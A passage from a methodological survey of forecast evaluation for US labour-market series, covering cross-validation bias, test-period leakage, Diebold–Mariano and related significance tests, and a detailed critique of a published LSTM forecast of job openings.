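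Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that even unpredictable errors are not enough. Let $\mu_i$ be the predictable part of the target in row $i$, $\varepsilon_i$ the unpredictable part, with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\tilde\mu_{-i}$ the prediction from a model fitted without that row. When each row in turn is left out, the expected cross-validation error is

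$$\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} E(\mu_i - \tilde\mu_{-i})^2 - \frac{2}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} E(\tilde\mu_{-i}\,\varepsilon_i)$$

The middle term measures how close the model comes to the truth, and the last term is the bias. In an AR(1), $\varepsilon_i$ stays in the data when row $i$ is left out, because it is part of $y_i$, the predictor in the next row. The fitted coefficient therefore still depends on $\varepsilon_i$, so the bias is generally not zero and can differ between models. It fades as the sample grows, but Lusompa does not estimate its size for a sample of a few hundred months.

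Forecasting tests give mixed evidence on whether tuning should use time-ordered validation. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared two ways of choosing model settings, random five-fold cross-validation and time-ordered validation on the last 25% of each training period, and always scored the forecasts on later months. For linear models, the time-ordered method lowered out-of-sample R² (the share of the target's variation that the forecasts explain) by 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points relative to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), while the random method did not differ significantly from the BIC. Across all the models tuned by cross-validation, the random method was at least as good as the time-ordered method for almost all series and horizons. The time-ordered method did worst in recessions, perhaps because the latest 25% of the data often come from an expansion.

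Goulet Coulombe and colleagues conclude that K-fold cross-validation is the best practice for tuning. In their quarterly results with many predictors, however, it lowered R² by 8.3 points relative to the BIC, and time-ordered validation lowered it by 6.7. The BIC is therefore the safer choice for linear models.

Block cross-validation, which Lusompa suggests, is a compromise that leaves out runs of consecutive months. Some versions also drop the months on either side. *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD* (2019) shows that an earlier argument for the consistency of one such version fails, so the theory of that version is unfinished. *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models*, a comparison on 174 real series, finds that blocked cross-validation works for stationary series, whose mean and variance are stable. For other series, repeated tests on later periods gave the most accurate estimates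 of error.

Job openings, which surged in 2021–22, belong with the other series. K-fold cross-validation is defensible for choosing settings within the training period, since a bad choice will show up in the later test. It is not a good basis for a study's reported accuracy.

### Repeated looks at the test period

A researcher can follow all these rules and still leak information by trying many models on the test period and reporting the best. Stopping a network's training when its test error is lowest has the same effect. Early stopping therefore needs a separate validation period, such as the 10% of the data that Albelali and Ahmed set aside in their three-way split.

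In Gogas's test on US unemployment, gradient boosting had a twelve-month RMSE 19% below that of the no-change forecast. But cross-validation on the earlier data had selected linear regression, which was 16% worse than no-change. Someone who had compared the models on the test period would probably have reported the 19% improvement as a finding.

Readers often can't detect this leak from the paper. Possible signs are a test error below the validation error, or a final model chosen for no stated reason. The remedy is to choose the model on the training period, use the test period once, and report how many models were considered. Hindsight is harder to remove. If a researcher switches from forecasting levels to forecasting changes because random forests missed the 2021–22 surge, those months have already influenced the choice of model, and only data published after that decision can provide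 a clean test.

Gogas also simulated 200 datasets in which the target followed a random walk, so no model could beat the no-change forecast except by luck. Each test period lasted 60 months. The model that did best of ten on the test period beat the no-change forecast in 32% of the datasets. Choosing the model by cross-validation on the training period lowered the share only to 21–25%, because a model can beat the no-change forecast by luck in a short test even without leakage.

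## Deciding whether a difference in error is more than chance

When two forecasts have different RMSEs over a test period, the difference may be due to chance. A significance test estimates how often a difference at least that large would appear between forecasts that are equally accurate in the long run. Researchers usually call the difference significant if this would happen less than 5% of the time.

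### The Diebold–Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test for a pair of forecasts in 1995. It starts from the loss $L(e)$, the cost of an error $e$, which is usually the squared error. The loss difference in month $t$ is

$$d_t = L(e_{1,t}) - L(e_{2,t})$$

A negative $d_t$ means forecast 1 was better in that month. The null hypothesis is that the expected value of $d_t$ is zero. Both forecasts tend to miss the same surprises, so taking the difference month by month removes much of that shared noise.

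If the loss differences are uncorrelated from month to month, their average $\bar d$ over $n$ months has a variance of $\gamma_0/n$, where $\gamma_0$ is the variance of a single difference. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the Diebold–Mariano statistic:

$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\gamma_0/n}}, \qquad \hat\gamma_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(d_t - \bar d)^2$$

With many months of data, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) warns that this threshold can be unreliable in small samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, describe the usual correction, which dates from 1997. For a forecast horizon of $h$ months, it is

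$$\text{DM}^* = \text{DM}\times\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

For forecasts one month ahead, the correction multiplies the statistic by 0.957 for a 12-month test and 0.992 for a 60-month test. Researchers compare the result with a Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which has higher thresholds than the normal distribution.

*Forecasting in the Fog* uses the same test to compare machine-learning models with a traditional inflation equation, and to compare each model's errors on real-time data with its errors on revised data.

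### Job postings against a no-change forecast

Online job postings seem an obvious predictor of job openings. In EPI's *Historically, Indeed job posting closely relate to total job openings*, the Economic Policy Institute regressed JOLTS openings on an index of postings from the job site Indeed. With openings in thousands, the equation is

$$\text{openings} = 64.977 \times \text{postings index} - 250.96$$

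The regression has an R² of 0.91. EPI used it to show that the two series move together, not to forecast, but EPI's monthly table allows a comparison with the no-change forecast. The table below covers the last twelve months for which EPI had both figures. Errors are actual minus predicted, in thousands. The loss difference is the squared no-change error minus the squared regression error, calculated before rounding.

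| Month | Openings | Regression prediction | Regression error | No-change error | Loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 7,103 | 7,614.5 | −511.5 | −546 | 36,527 |
| October | 7,615 | 7,239.5 | 375.5 | 512 | 121,175 |
| November | 8,031 | 7,160.3 | 870.7 | 416 | −585,113 |
| December | 7,508 | 7,158.3 | 349.7 | −523 | 151,254 |
| January 2025 | 7,762 | 7,228.5 | 533.5 | 254 | −220,110 |
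| February | 7,480 | 7,235.0 | 245.0 | −282 | 19,496 |
| March | 7,200 | 7,023.8 | 176.2 | −280 | 47,361 |
| April | 7,395 | 7,024.5 | 370.5 | 195 | −99,268 |
| May | 7,712 | 6,782.1 | 929.9 | 317 | −764,212 |
| June | 7,357 | 6,944.5 | 412.5 | −355 | −44,091 |
| July | 7,208 | 7,160.9 | 47.1 | −149 | 19,985 |
| August | 7,227 | 6,899.1 | 327.9 | 19 | −107,180 |

The no-change error for September uses August 2024's figure of 7,649. The test then takes five steps:

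1. The mean squared error is 245,047 for the regression and 126,366 for the no-change forecast. Their square roots give RMSEs of 495 and 355 thousand openings.
2. The average loss difference is 126,366 − 245,047 = −118,681.
3. The variance of the twelve loss differences is about 72.58 billion, so their standard deviation is about 269,400. Dividing by √12 gives a standard error of about 77,800.
4. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is −118,681 / 77,800, or −1.53.
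5. The small-sample correction multiplies this by √(11/12), which gives −1.46. With 11 degrees of freedom, the 5% threshold is ±2.20 and the p-value is about 0.17.

The regression's RMSE is 39% higher than the no-change forecast's, but the difference is not statistically significant. Each method was more accurate in six of the twelve months, and November and May account for 95% of the total loss difference. If the average gap and its variability stayed the same, a test would need roughly 40 to 45 months of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

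The comparison favours the regression in one respect, because the regression was fitted to data that included the twelve months on which the table scores it. The evidence for this is that its errors from October 2020 to August 2025 sum to zero, as they do when a regression with a constant is fitted to exactly those months.

The openings figures are also revised, so neither column shows the errors a forecaster would have made at the time. The March 2026 annual revision has since lowered openings in almost every month of 2025. The regression's predictions were too low in all eight months of 2025 in the table, so using the current figures would probably narrow the gap.

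Postings have the advantage of coming out about a month before the JOLTS figure, and sometimes even before the previous month's openings. In that case, a no-change forecast would have to be based on the figure from two months earlier. Over these twelve months, that forecast had an RMSE of 405 thousand, still below the regression's 495 thousand.

The regression did poorly partly because its predictions were too low in eleven of the twelve months. A forecaster could avoid this by adding the monthly change in the prediction to the last known level of openings, but this would have lowered the RMSE only slightly, to 478 thousand. In this short period, changes in postings gave little useful information about changes in openings.

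### Why a high R² proves little

R² compares a forecast's squared errors with those of the average over the scored period:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t e_t^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar y)^2}$$

That is a very weak benchmark for a series that moves far from its average. Between November 2020 and August 2025, openings rose from 6.8 million to 12.1 million, then fell to 7.2 million. The no-change forecast had an R² of about 0.92 over those months, slightly above the 0.91 that EPI reports for the postings regression.

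In the twelve months of the worked example, openings stayed between 7.1 and 8.0 million. The R² was −2.5 for the regression and −0.8 for the no-change forecast, so the average of those twelve months would have been more accurate than either, although no forecaster could have known it in advance. R² can therefore fall from excellent to terrible because the series varies less, even if the forecast errors stay about the same size.

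A more useful version puts the no-change forecast's squared errors in the denominator. It equals one minus the square of the relative RMSE and is −0.94 for the postings regression in the worked example.

### Horizons above one month

Because forecasts several months ahead cover overlapping periods, even good forecasts at horizon $h$ can have errors that are correlated up to $h-1$ months apart. The variance in the Diebold–Mariano statistic therefore becomes

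$$\hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k$$

where $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between loss differences $k$ months apart. Suppose that a 60-month test at three months ahead gives a statistic of 2.5 when the researcher ignores this overlap. If the correlations are 0.6 at one month and 0.3 at two, the variance is 2.8 times as large and the statistic falls to 1.49. The small-sample correction lowers it further, to 1.43, so an apparently clear result is no longer significant.

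This estimate of the variance can be negative when there are few forecasts, which makes the statistic impossible to compute. In simulations by Harvey and colleagues at six periods ahead, this happened more than 40% of the time with eight forecasts, about 20% of the time with 16, and rarely with 64. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative variance as zero, but that always makes the difference significant in a two-sided test.

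One alternative is to weight the covariances less as distance increases (Bartlett weights), which prevents negative estimates. Harvey and colleagues got the best results from a different estimator, which Coroneo and Iacone had proposed for this test with its own critical values.

The choice of estimator matters in longer tests too. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) compares the standard formula with one in which the number of covariances depends on the length of the test. The second formula tends to give larger variances and therefore smaller test statistics. Researchers should choose the estimator before they see the results and report which one they used.

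### When the benchmark is a special case of the model

An autoregressive model with one lag nests the smaller no-change model, meaning that it produces the same forecast if its constant is zero and its coefficient is one. If the smaller model is true, error in estimating the larger model's extra coefficients makes its forecasts worse. *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (Clark and West, 2006) shows that the ordinary comparison of squared errors is therefore biased against the larger model.

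They correct for this by subtracting the squared gap between the two forecasts from the larger model's squared error. With $\hat y_1$ from the benchmark and $\hat y_2$ from the larger model, the adjusted difference is

$$f_t = e_{1,t}^2 - \left[e_{2,t}^2 - (\hat y_{1,t} - \hat y_{2,t})^2\right] = 2\,e_{1,t}\,(\hat y_{2,t} - \hat y_{1,t})$$

The second form shows that $f_t$ is positive when the larger model's forecast differs from the benchmark's in the right direction, for example when it predicts more openings in a month for which the benchmark was too low. The researcher divides the average of $f_t$ by its standard error and uses a one-sided threshold of 1.645 for the 5% level, because only a positive average favours the larger model.

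Suppose the benchmark's mean squared error is 90,000, the larger model's is 91,000, and the average squared gap between their forecasts is 4,000. The adjusted difference is 90,000 − (91,000 − 4,000), or 3,000 in favour of the larger model, even though its forecasts were less accurate. If that result is significant, the extra predictors contain real information, but in this test estimating the larger model added more error than that information removed. This is useful to a researcher looking for predictors, but someone choosing between the two forecasts today should still prefer the benchmark.

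Clark and West checked the method in 48 sets of simulations in which the smaller model was true. At a nominal 10% level, the adjusted test wrongly rejected the smaller model in about 8% of simulations in the median set, compared with less than 1% for the unadjusted test. Their theory covers linear models fitted by least squares and may not carry over to random forests or neural networks. The Clark–West test does not apply to the postings regression, which does not include past openings and so cannot reduce to the no-change forecast.

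### Comparing many models

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, defines data snooping as using the same data more than once for inference or model selection. If a researcher runs ten independent tests at the 5% level and none of the models is truly better than the benchmark, there is a 40% chance that at least one test is significant. The Holm procedure corrects for this by multiplying the smallest of the ten p-values by ten, the next smallest by nine, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the procedure raises it to match.

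White's Reality Check instead tests all the models together. It uses the largest average improvement over the benchmark, and asks how large that maximum would be if no model were better. To find out, the researcher does the following:

1. Draw blocks of consecutive months at random from the test period until they form a series of the original length.
2. Recalculate every model's average improvement on that series, after subtracting its actual average so that no model has a built-in advantage.
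3. Record the largest improvement, and repeat about 1,000 times.
4. Take the share of these maxima that are at least as large as the actual one as the p-value.

Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (SPA) divides each model's improvement by its standard error. Suppose one model improves the mean squared error by 8,000 with a standard error of 10,000, and another improves it by 5,000 with a standard error of 2,000. The Reality Check uses the largest improvement, 8,000, whereas the SPA test uses the largest ratio, which is the second model's 2.5 rather than the first's 0.8. The SPA test also gives less influence to models that are clearly worse than the benchmark, so adding bad models to the comparison does less to make a good one harder to detect.

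Both tests need every model the researcher tried, including those left out of the paper. Gogas notes that the tests do not protect against a search over different datasets, targets or settings.

*The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) introduces a way to compare models without a benchmark. The method first tests whether all the models have equal expected loss. If the test rejects this, the researcher keeps removing the worst model and retesting the rest until the test no longer rejects. The remaining models form the confidence set. With enough data, a 90% set has at least a 90% chance of containing all the models that are truly best.

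If the data contain little information, many models stay in the set, including some poor ones. Staying in the set is therefore weak evidence for a model, and removal is stronger evidence against it.

Hansen and colleagues applied the method to an earlier dispute over whether any model could beat a no-change forecast of US inflation. Much of the dispute arose because two studies used the same name for different benchmarks. One carried forward the last month's inflation rate, and the other carried forward the rate over the past year. The monthly version never stayed in the confidence set. The yearly version had the lowest mean squared error of all the forecasts in the later, calmer period.

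### Five reporting rules on simulated data

The 200 random-walk datasets that Gogas simulated were half of a larger experiment on how often common ways of reporting results lead to false claims. The experiment had four designs, each with 100 datasets of 300 months, and ran ten machine-learning configurations on every dataset, with the last 60 months as the test period. In two designs, the target was a random walk, so any apparent success was false. In the other two, last month's value of one predictor explained 5% or 30% of the variance of the target's monthly change.

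The table shows the percentage of datasets with a success under each of five rules. The first, third and fourth rules apply to the model chosen by cross-validation on the training period.

| Rule | Random walk, unrelated predictors | Random walk, random-walk predictors | Weak signal (5%) | Strong signal (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test R² is at least 0.5 | 92 | 95 | 100 | 99 |
| Best of ten on the test period beats no-change | 32 | 32 | 49 | 87 |
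| Chosen model beats no-change, without a significance test | 25 | 21 | 41 | 81 |
| Chosen model beats no-change and Diebold–Mariano p is below 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 36 |
| SPA test over all ten models has p below 0.05 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 43 |

The R² rule is useless here because forecasts pass it almost every time, whether or not there is anything to predict. The median R² on the random walks was 0.84.

The strict rule, which adds a Diebold–Mariano test, almost eliminated false successes but also missed most of the real ones. A predictor that explains 30% of the variance of the monthly change can lower the RMSE by up to 16%. With 60 test months, the strict rule detected this signal in 36% of the datasets. The weak signal can lower the RMSE by at most 2.5%, and the rule detected it in 5%. Failing to beat the benchmark significantly in a test of this length is therefore poor evidence that a model is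 useless.

The SPA test found the strong signal slightly more often, in 43% of the datasets, and its false-success rate was still at or below 5%. The Reality Check gave no successes in any design. The Clark–West test detected the strong signal in 85% of the datasets, but gave false successes in 13% of the datasets with random-walk predictors.

Gogas develops 4Cast Lab, the software used in the simulation, which bases its default verdict on the strict rule. That is a reason for some caution, although the correct answer in each design is known and the paper comes with replication files. The simulation also exposed a bug in the software. When no model had a lower error than the benchmark, an earlier version gave the SPA test a p-value near 0 instead of 1, which produced false successes in 22% and 32% of the datasets in the two random-walk designs. The table uses the corrected version.

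On the 59 real series from the M4 competition, the same rules greatly reduced the number of series for which the chosen model counted as better than the benchmark. When the models predicted levels one month ahead, the chosen model had a lower RMSE than the benchmark for 69% of the series, but a significantly lower one for only 44%. At twelve months, the shares were 36% and 8%.

Even a large sample may not show whether a difference in error is more than chance. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) tested the average forecasts of several LSTMs and of several simpler recurrent networks on 966 days of the S&P 500 share index. Both had slightly higher RMSEs than the no-change forecast, with Diebold–Mariano statistics of 1.35 and 1.15. The paper rightly concludes that the test lacked the power to tell the forecasts apart, not that the networks are as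 accurate as no-change.

### When a few pandemic months decide the result

A few extreme months can dominate an RMSE because it squares the errors. The no-change forecast's errors for job openings in March and April 2020 add up to 2.4 million, so together they contribute at least as much squared error as 32 months with errors of 300,000 each. The effect is stronger for unemployment, where the jump in April 2020 accounts for about 86% of the no-change forecast's squared error at one month ahead in Gogas's test. At twelve months ahead, a single shock affects many more errors, because every forecast made in the year before the collapse can miss it.

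A huge shock also weakens the Diebold–Mariano test. Suppose that two forecasts have equal losses in every month but one, when their losses differ by $D$. At one month ahead, the average difference and its variance are

$$\bar d = \frac{D}{n}, \qquad \hat\gamma_0 = \frac{D^2(n-1)}{n^2}$$

The corrected statistic is then exactly 1 or −1, whatever the size of $D$, because a larger shock raises the average difference and its standard error by the same proportion. The result can therefore never be significant.

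Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove a more general version of this result and illustrate it with forecasts of US nominal GDP. They compared professional forecasters' estimates of growth in the current quarter with a benchmark of zero growth. From 2000 to 2019, the professionals' RMSE was 0.22 times the benchmark's, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic was −7.27. Adding the first three quarters of 2020 improved the ratio to 0.16, but the statistic weakened to −1.92 and was no longer significant at the 5% level, which requires an absolute value of 2.03.

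Researchers can exclude such months, use absolute errors, or score subperiods separately. To see how much the choice matters, suppose a test covers 93 months. In 91 of them, a model misses by 280,000 openings and the no-change forecast by 300,000. In the other two, during the pandemic, the model misses by 2.0 million and the no-change forecast by 1.2 million. The errors below are in thousands.

| Score | Model | No-change | Ratio |
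|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, all months | 403 | 345 | 1.17 |
| RMSE, without the two pandemic months | 280 | 300 | 0.93 |
| Mean absolute error, all months | 317 | 319 | 0.99 |

The model is 17% worse, 7% better or about equal, depending on the score.

Iacone and colleagues recommend excluding the short period of instability from the main comparison. This gives a clear result for ordinary months, but it omits the months in which forecast errors may do the most harm. Researchers could also drop whichever months their model forecast badly, so they should fix the dates in advance and report the full-sample result as well. Months excluded from the scoring remain in the inputs, so a model with twelve lags still uses April 2020 in its one-month-ahead forecasts up to April 2021.

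Absolute loss keeps every month and limits the influence of the extreme ones. But it also changes which forecast is best, from the mean of the possible outcomes under squared loss to the median. A small chance of a collapse in hiring shifts the mean but may barely move the median. The postings example has no such collapse, and the corrected statistic is almost the same under both losses, at −1.47 with absolute errors and −1.46 with squared errors.

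Comparing errors across subperiods shows whether a model's advantage lasted or came from one episode. Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test calculates a Diebold–Mariano-type statistic over a moving window and uses the largest value. Taking the largest value from many windows requires a higher threshold than a single test would, about 3.01 when each window covers 30% of the test period. Much shorter windows give too many false positives, so the test cannot isolate two or three pandemic months.

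For those months, Iacone and colleagues suggest separate tests. If the date of the shock is known, a researcher can check whether the loss difference in that episode is unusually large compared with normal times. In simulations with 80 periods, they made one forecaster's data much noisier in only the last period. The Diebold–Mariano test detected the difference in 3% of the samples, and the separate test in 67%. A significant result shows that the forecasts performed differently in that episode, but it is weak evidence of how they will perform in the next crisis.

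A test period without a crisis can mislead in the opposite direction. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) studies forecasts that give a range instead of a single number, scored by the width of the range plus a penalty for a miss, when the outcome falls outside it. If the test period has no misses, the narrower range always scores better. With a 1% chance of a miss each month, a 60-month test has no misses about 55% of the time, and the Diebold–Mariano test can then favour a range that is too narrow.

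## Checking a published claim: a neural network for US job openings

In *Forecasting Labor Demand* (March 2025), Kim's LSTM predicted US job openings with a lower RMSE than the classical models at every setting Kim tried. But a no-change forecast updated every month would have had less than half the network's error.

### The experiment

Kim used monthly data from January 2001 to December 2020, training the network on the first 70%, up to December 2014, and testing it on the remaining 72 months. Kim started with 318 candidate series, filled their gaps with the next available value, and ranked them with CatBoost, a gradient-boosting program. The 20 highest-ranked series became the network's inputs.

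The network had six LSTM layers and about 390,000 parameters. Its input was two months of data at a time, and training made 50 passes through the training data. Kim left out dropout because it gave worse results in early experiments. Kim compared the network with an AR model, ARIMA, SARIMA (the seasonal form of ARIMA) and Holt–Winters smoothing, all of which used only past openings. Kim averaged the results over 50 runs and repeated the comparison for "lags" of one to four, but did not define "lag" for each model. The table gives RMSE in thousands of openings and MAPE as Kim printed it.

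| Model | Measure | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | RMSE | 2,406 | 2,418 | 1,992 | 2,048 | 2,216 |
| ARIMA | RMSE | 1,789 | 1,792 | 1,721 | 1,784 | 1,772 |
| SARIMA | RMSE | 1,437 | 1,405 | 1,015 | 1,455 | 1,328 |
| Holt–Winters | RMSE | – | 821 | 788 | 1,430 | 1,013 |
| LSTM | RMSE | 785 | 740 | 755 | 1,037 | 829 |
| AR | MAPE | 33.51 | 29.44 | 27.11 | 27.86 | 29.48 |
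| ARIMA | MAPE | 24.72 | 24.78 | 23.63 | 24.65 | 24.45 |
| SARIMA | MAPE | 19.11 | 18.56 | 12.82 | 19.01 | 17.38 |
| Holt–Winters | MAPE | – | 8.09 | 7.76 | 15.42 | 10.42 |
| LSTM | MAPE | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Kim attributes the result to the network's many economic inputs, which let it capture nonlinear patterns that models of a single series miss.

### Percentages and fractions in one table

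The LSTM's printed MAPE of 0.11 is a fraction, meaning 11%. Read as a percentage, it would be about a hundred times smaller than its rivals' MAPEs, even though the LSTM's RMSE is close to that of Holt–Winters. Over 72 months, the LSTM's RMSE of 755,000 implies a mean absolute error of at least 755,000/√72, or about 89,000. Openings never exceeded 7.6 million in the test period, so the MAPE must have been at least about 1.2%. Kim (2025) printed MAPE as a fraction for every model in a follow-up study two months later, *Unemployment Dynamics Forecasting with Machine-Learning Regression Models*.

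With the units corrected, Holt–Winters has a lower MAPE than the LSTM at lag 2 (8.1% against 9%) and lag 3 (7.8% against 11%), and the two are about equal at lag 4. The LSTM still has the lower RMSE, by 10%, 4% and 27% at lags 2, 3 and 4.

The averages also cover different lags, three for Holt–Winters and four for the LSTM, because Kim left out Holt–Winters at lag 1, saying that one period was too short to capture seasonality. Over lags 2 to 4, the LSTM's average RMSE is 844, 17% below that of Holt–Winters, but its average MAPE is higher, at 11.7% compared with 10.4% for Holt–Winters.

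Kim's reason for leaving out lag 1 suggests that the lag set the season length in the Holt–Winters model. If so, the model fitted patterns that repeat every two, three or four months, although the natural choice for monthly data is a season of twelve months.

### Why the classical models did so badly

An AR model that receives each month's actual figure should miss the next month's by a few hundred thousand openings, not two million. Kim's classical models probably forecast all 72 months from December 2014 without any later data, which would explain the larger error. This can be checked using FRED's official series as of August 2026.

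Openings averaged 3,818 thousand over the training period and stood at 5,130 thousand at its end. An AR(1) model that forecasts the whole test period from that point, with a coefficient of 0.95, gives

$$\hat{y}_{T+h|T} = 3{,}818 + 0.95^h\,(5{,}130 - 3{,}818)$$

where $T$ is December 2014. This forecast has an RMSE of 2,399 and a MAPE of 33.5%. Kim reports 2,406 and 33.51% for the AR model at lag 1. The coefficient is a guess, but a single guess reproduces both numbers. If the same equation receives the previous month's actual openings each time, its RMSE falls to 363.

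ARIMA's scores fit the same explanation. A constant forecast of 4.7 million would have had an RMSE of about 1,800 and a MAPE of about 25%, close to what Kim reports for ARIMA at three of the four lags. Kim also says that Holt–Winters followed the rise in openings well but not the fall, as would happen if the model extended its last trend for six years.

The LSTM appears to have received new values of its 20 inputs throughout the test period, so its lead over AR and ARIMA mainly reflects the value of six years of new data.

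### The missing benchmark

Kim did not test a no-change forecast. On FRED's figures, that forecast had a one-month-ahead RMSE of 339,000 openings and a MAPE of 4.0% from January 2015 to December 2020. March, April and May 2020 account for 46% of its total squared error. For 2015–2019 alone, its RMSE was 250,000 openings.

The table sets Kim's best result for each of four models beside simple rules scored on the same months.

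| Forecast | Openings data it used | RMSE, thousands |
|---|---|---|
| No-change | Up to the previous month | 339 |
| AR(1), coefficient 0.95, updated monthly | Up to the previous month | 363 |
| Kim's LSTM, lag 2 | None among its listed inputs | 740 |
| Straight line from December 2014 | Up to December 2014 | 769 |
| Kim's Holt–Winters, lag 3 | Apparently up to December 2014 | 788 |
| Constant at the December 2014 level | Up to December 2014 | 1,410 |
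| Kim's ARIMA, lag 3 | Apparently up to December 2014 | 1,721 |
| Kim's AR, lag 3 | Apparently up to December 2014 | 1,992 |

The LSTM's lowest RMSE is 2.2 times that of the no-change forecast. If Kim's lags are actually forecast horizons, the LSTM should be compared with no-change forecasts one, two, three and four months ahead. Those forecasts had RMSEs of 339, 448, 503 and 526, still well below the LSTM's 785, 740, 755 and 1,037.

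The straight line rises by 42,700 openings a month, the average increase over the five years to December 2014. It could have been drawn at the end of the training period, and it did about as well as the network. Its accuracy depends on the choice of five years, though. The line's RMSE would have been 653 with the average increase over the previous three years, and 1,084 with the average over ten.

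Openings had a standard deviation of 693 thousand within the test period, so a constant forecast equal to that period's average would have beaten the LSTM at every lag. Nobody could have known that average in advance, but the comparison shows how little of the month-to-month movement the network captured.

Kim used an earlier vintage of the data than the one used here, which may change these figures slightly, but revisions to the series are far too small to account for a gap of 400,000.

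### What went into the network

Kim's list of 20 inputs does not include past job openings. The network apparently had to infer the level of openings from other series, without the past value that makes the no-change forecast accurate. Openings were also higher in 68 of the 72 test months than in any training month, so the network had few training examples near those levels.

Kim printed the monthly values of all 20 inputs in an appendix, which makes a closer check possible. Six of the columns begin with a single value repeated for more than four years, the mark of backward filling. Two of these runs last beyond the end of the training period:

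- The column for crude oil runs, a measure of how much oil refineries process, holds −0.191 from January 2001 to November 2016. The series itself begins on 18 November 2016, according to Eulerpool's *United States API Crude Runs*.
- The column for gasoline stocks holds −1.726 from January 2001 to May 2017.

This leak probably hurt the network. Both columns were constant throughout training, so the network could not learn how openings respond to changes in them. Once the columns began to vary in the test period, the network's response depended largely on its random initial weights.

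Kim does not say whether CatBoost ranked the series on the training months alone, but the ranking almost certainly used months from the test period. Two of the chosen series are constant throughout the training months. A decision tree cannot split on a column that never changes, so a ranking on those months alone would have given both series an importance of zero, and they could hardly have reached the top 20 out of 318. Using test months to choose inputs is a form of leakage that can make a model look more accurate than it is.

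Kim also gave CatBoost no information about lags or the order of the months. The ranking therefore seems to reflect how well each series matches openings in the same month, rather than how well it predicts future openings.

Some of the labels in the appendix are wrong:

- The column labelled "Personal Consumption Expenditures" has the value 837 from December 2019 to November 2020. Trading Economics gives the record for annual US precipitation as 837.28 mm, in 2019, and the column's code ends in "PREC". The input is almost certainly rainfall.
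- The column labelled "Factory Orders" drops from 29,342 to 10,000 in December 2015. In that month the Federal Reserve cut the capital surplus of its regional banks to a new legal limit of $10 billion, as Dodd Frank Update reported. The column drops again in June 2018, from 7,500 to 6,825, just after Congress lowered the limit from $7.5 billion to $6.825 billion, a change described by the Federal Reserve (2018).
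- The "Employment-to-Population Ratio" column starts at 137,778, which is plainly a count of employed people in thousands.

These errors don't change the RMSE, because the labels are not an input to the network, but they undermine Kim's explanation that the LSTM succeeded by following key economic factors. The bank-surplus column may also have distorted what the network learned. It rose from 7,312 to more than 28,000 during the training period, then fell back below its starting point. Its values in the tight labour market of 2018–19 were closest to those in the weak market of 2001–02.

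Kim describes no validation period either. Kim chose the activation function, and chose to train without dropout, by comparing how well different versions performed. If Kim compared them on the test months, the LSTM had a further advantage over its rivals.

### Later work

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the job openings result. In a follow-up on US unemployment, Kim compared an LSTM with six other machine-learning methods, using 30 inputs and six ways of scaling them. Even with its best scaling, the LSTM had a mean squared error of 0.101 (an RMSE of 0.32 percentage points), compared with 0.018 (0.13 percentage points) for a random forest. Kim suggests that the sample was too small and unemployment too smooth for an LSTM to have an advantage. As in the job openings study, Kim did not include a no-change forecast for comparison.

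The follow-up also shows how sensitive the network is to input scaling. In the job openings study, Kim scaled the inputs by their median and interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data. For unemployment, that method gave the LSTM its worst result, an RMSE of 1.66 points. A different scaling method might therefore have improved the job openings forecasts considerably.

*Forecasting Labor Markets with LSTNet* (Abbouchi, Davila and colleagues, 2025) did include a no-change benchmark. The paper forecasts weekly changes in employment in ten US industries, with job openings among the inputs. LSTNet combines a recurrent network with filters for short patterns and a linear autoregressive part. It beat the benchmark in every industry, and its average RMSE in scaled units was about 0.33, against 0.97 for the benchmark.

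That comparison has a different flaw. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes these data monthly, and Abbouchi and colleagues interpolated them to get weekly values. A value interpolated between two monthly figures depends on the later one, so the inputs for one week can already depend on the monthly figure that determines the next week's value. Their benchmark also did suspiciously badly, with an average percentage error of 166% on a scale that stops at 200%, the score for always forecasting zero. On smoothly interpolated data, repeating the last weekly change should do much better.

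### What a rerun should change

Kim's experiment supports the narrow claim that a network with current economic data estimated the level of job openings in 2015–2020 better than AR, ARIMA and SARIMA models that apparently had no data after 2014. It does not show that an LSTM forecasts openings better than a classical model with equally recent data. It also cannot show that the network's nonlinearity helped, because no linear model received the same 20 inputs.

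A rerun could answer both questions with these changes:

1. Use the vintage available at each forecast origin. For August 2020, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job openings estimated rate and level changes* (2020) first showed a fall of 204,000 openings. The current figures show a fall of 101,000.
2. Give the network the latest published openings and have it predict the change from that level.
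3. Check every input against its source, and drop series that start after the training period ends.
4. Choose the inputs, scaling and network design on training data only.
5. Fix the horizon, and update every model with the same new data each month.
6. Add a no-change forecast and a penalised linear regression with the network's inputs.
7. Average the forecasts of the 50 runs, publish them month by month, and apply a Diebold–Mariano test. Kim shows the monthly forecasts only in charts, so readers cannot run the test themselves.

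The rerun should also cover the surge and decline in openings after 2020, which Kim left out although most of the data were available by March 2025. A new network would have to beat the no-change forecast, which had a one-month RMSE of 431 thousand over 2021–2025 on FRED's figures.

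## Results for vacancies, online postings and demand by occupation

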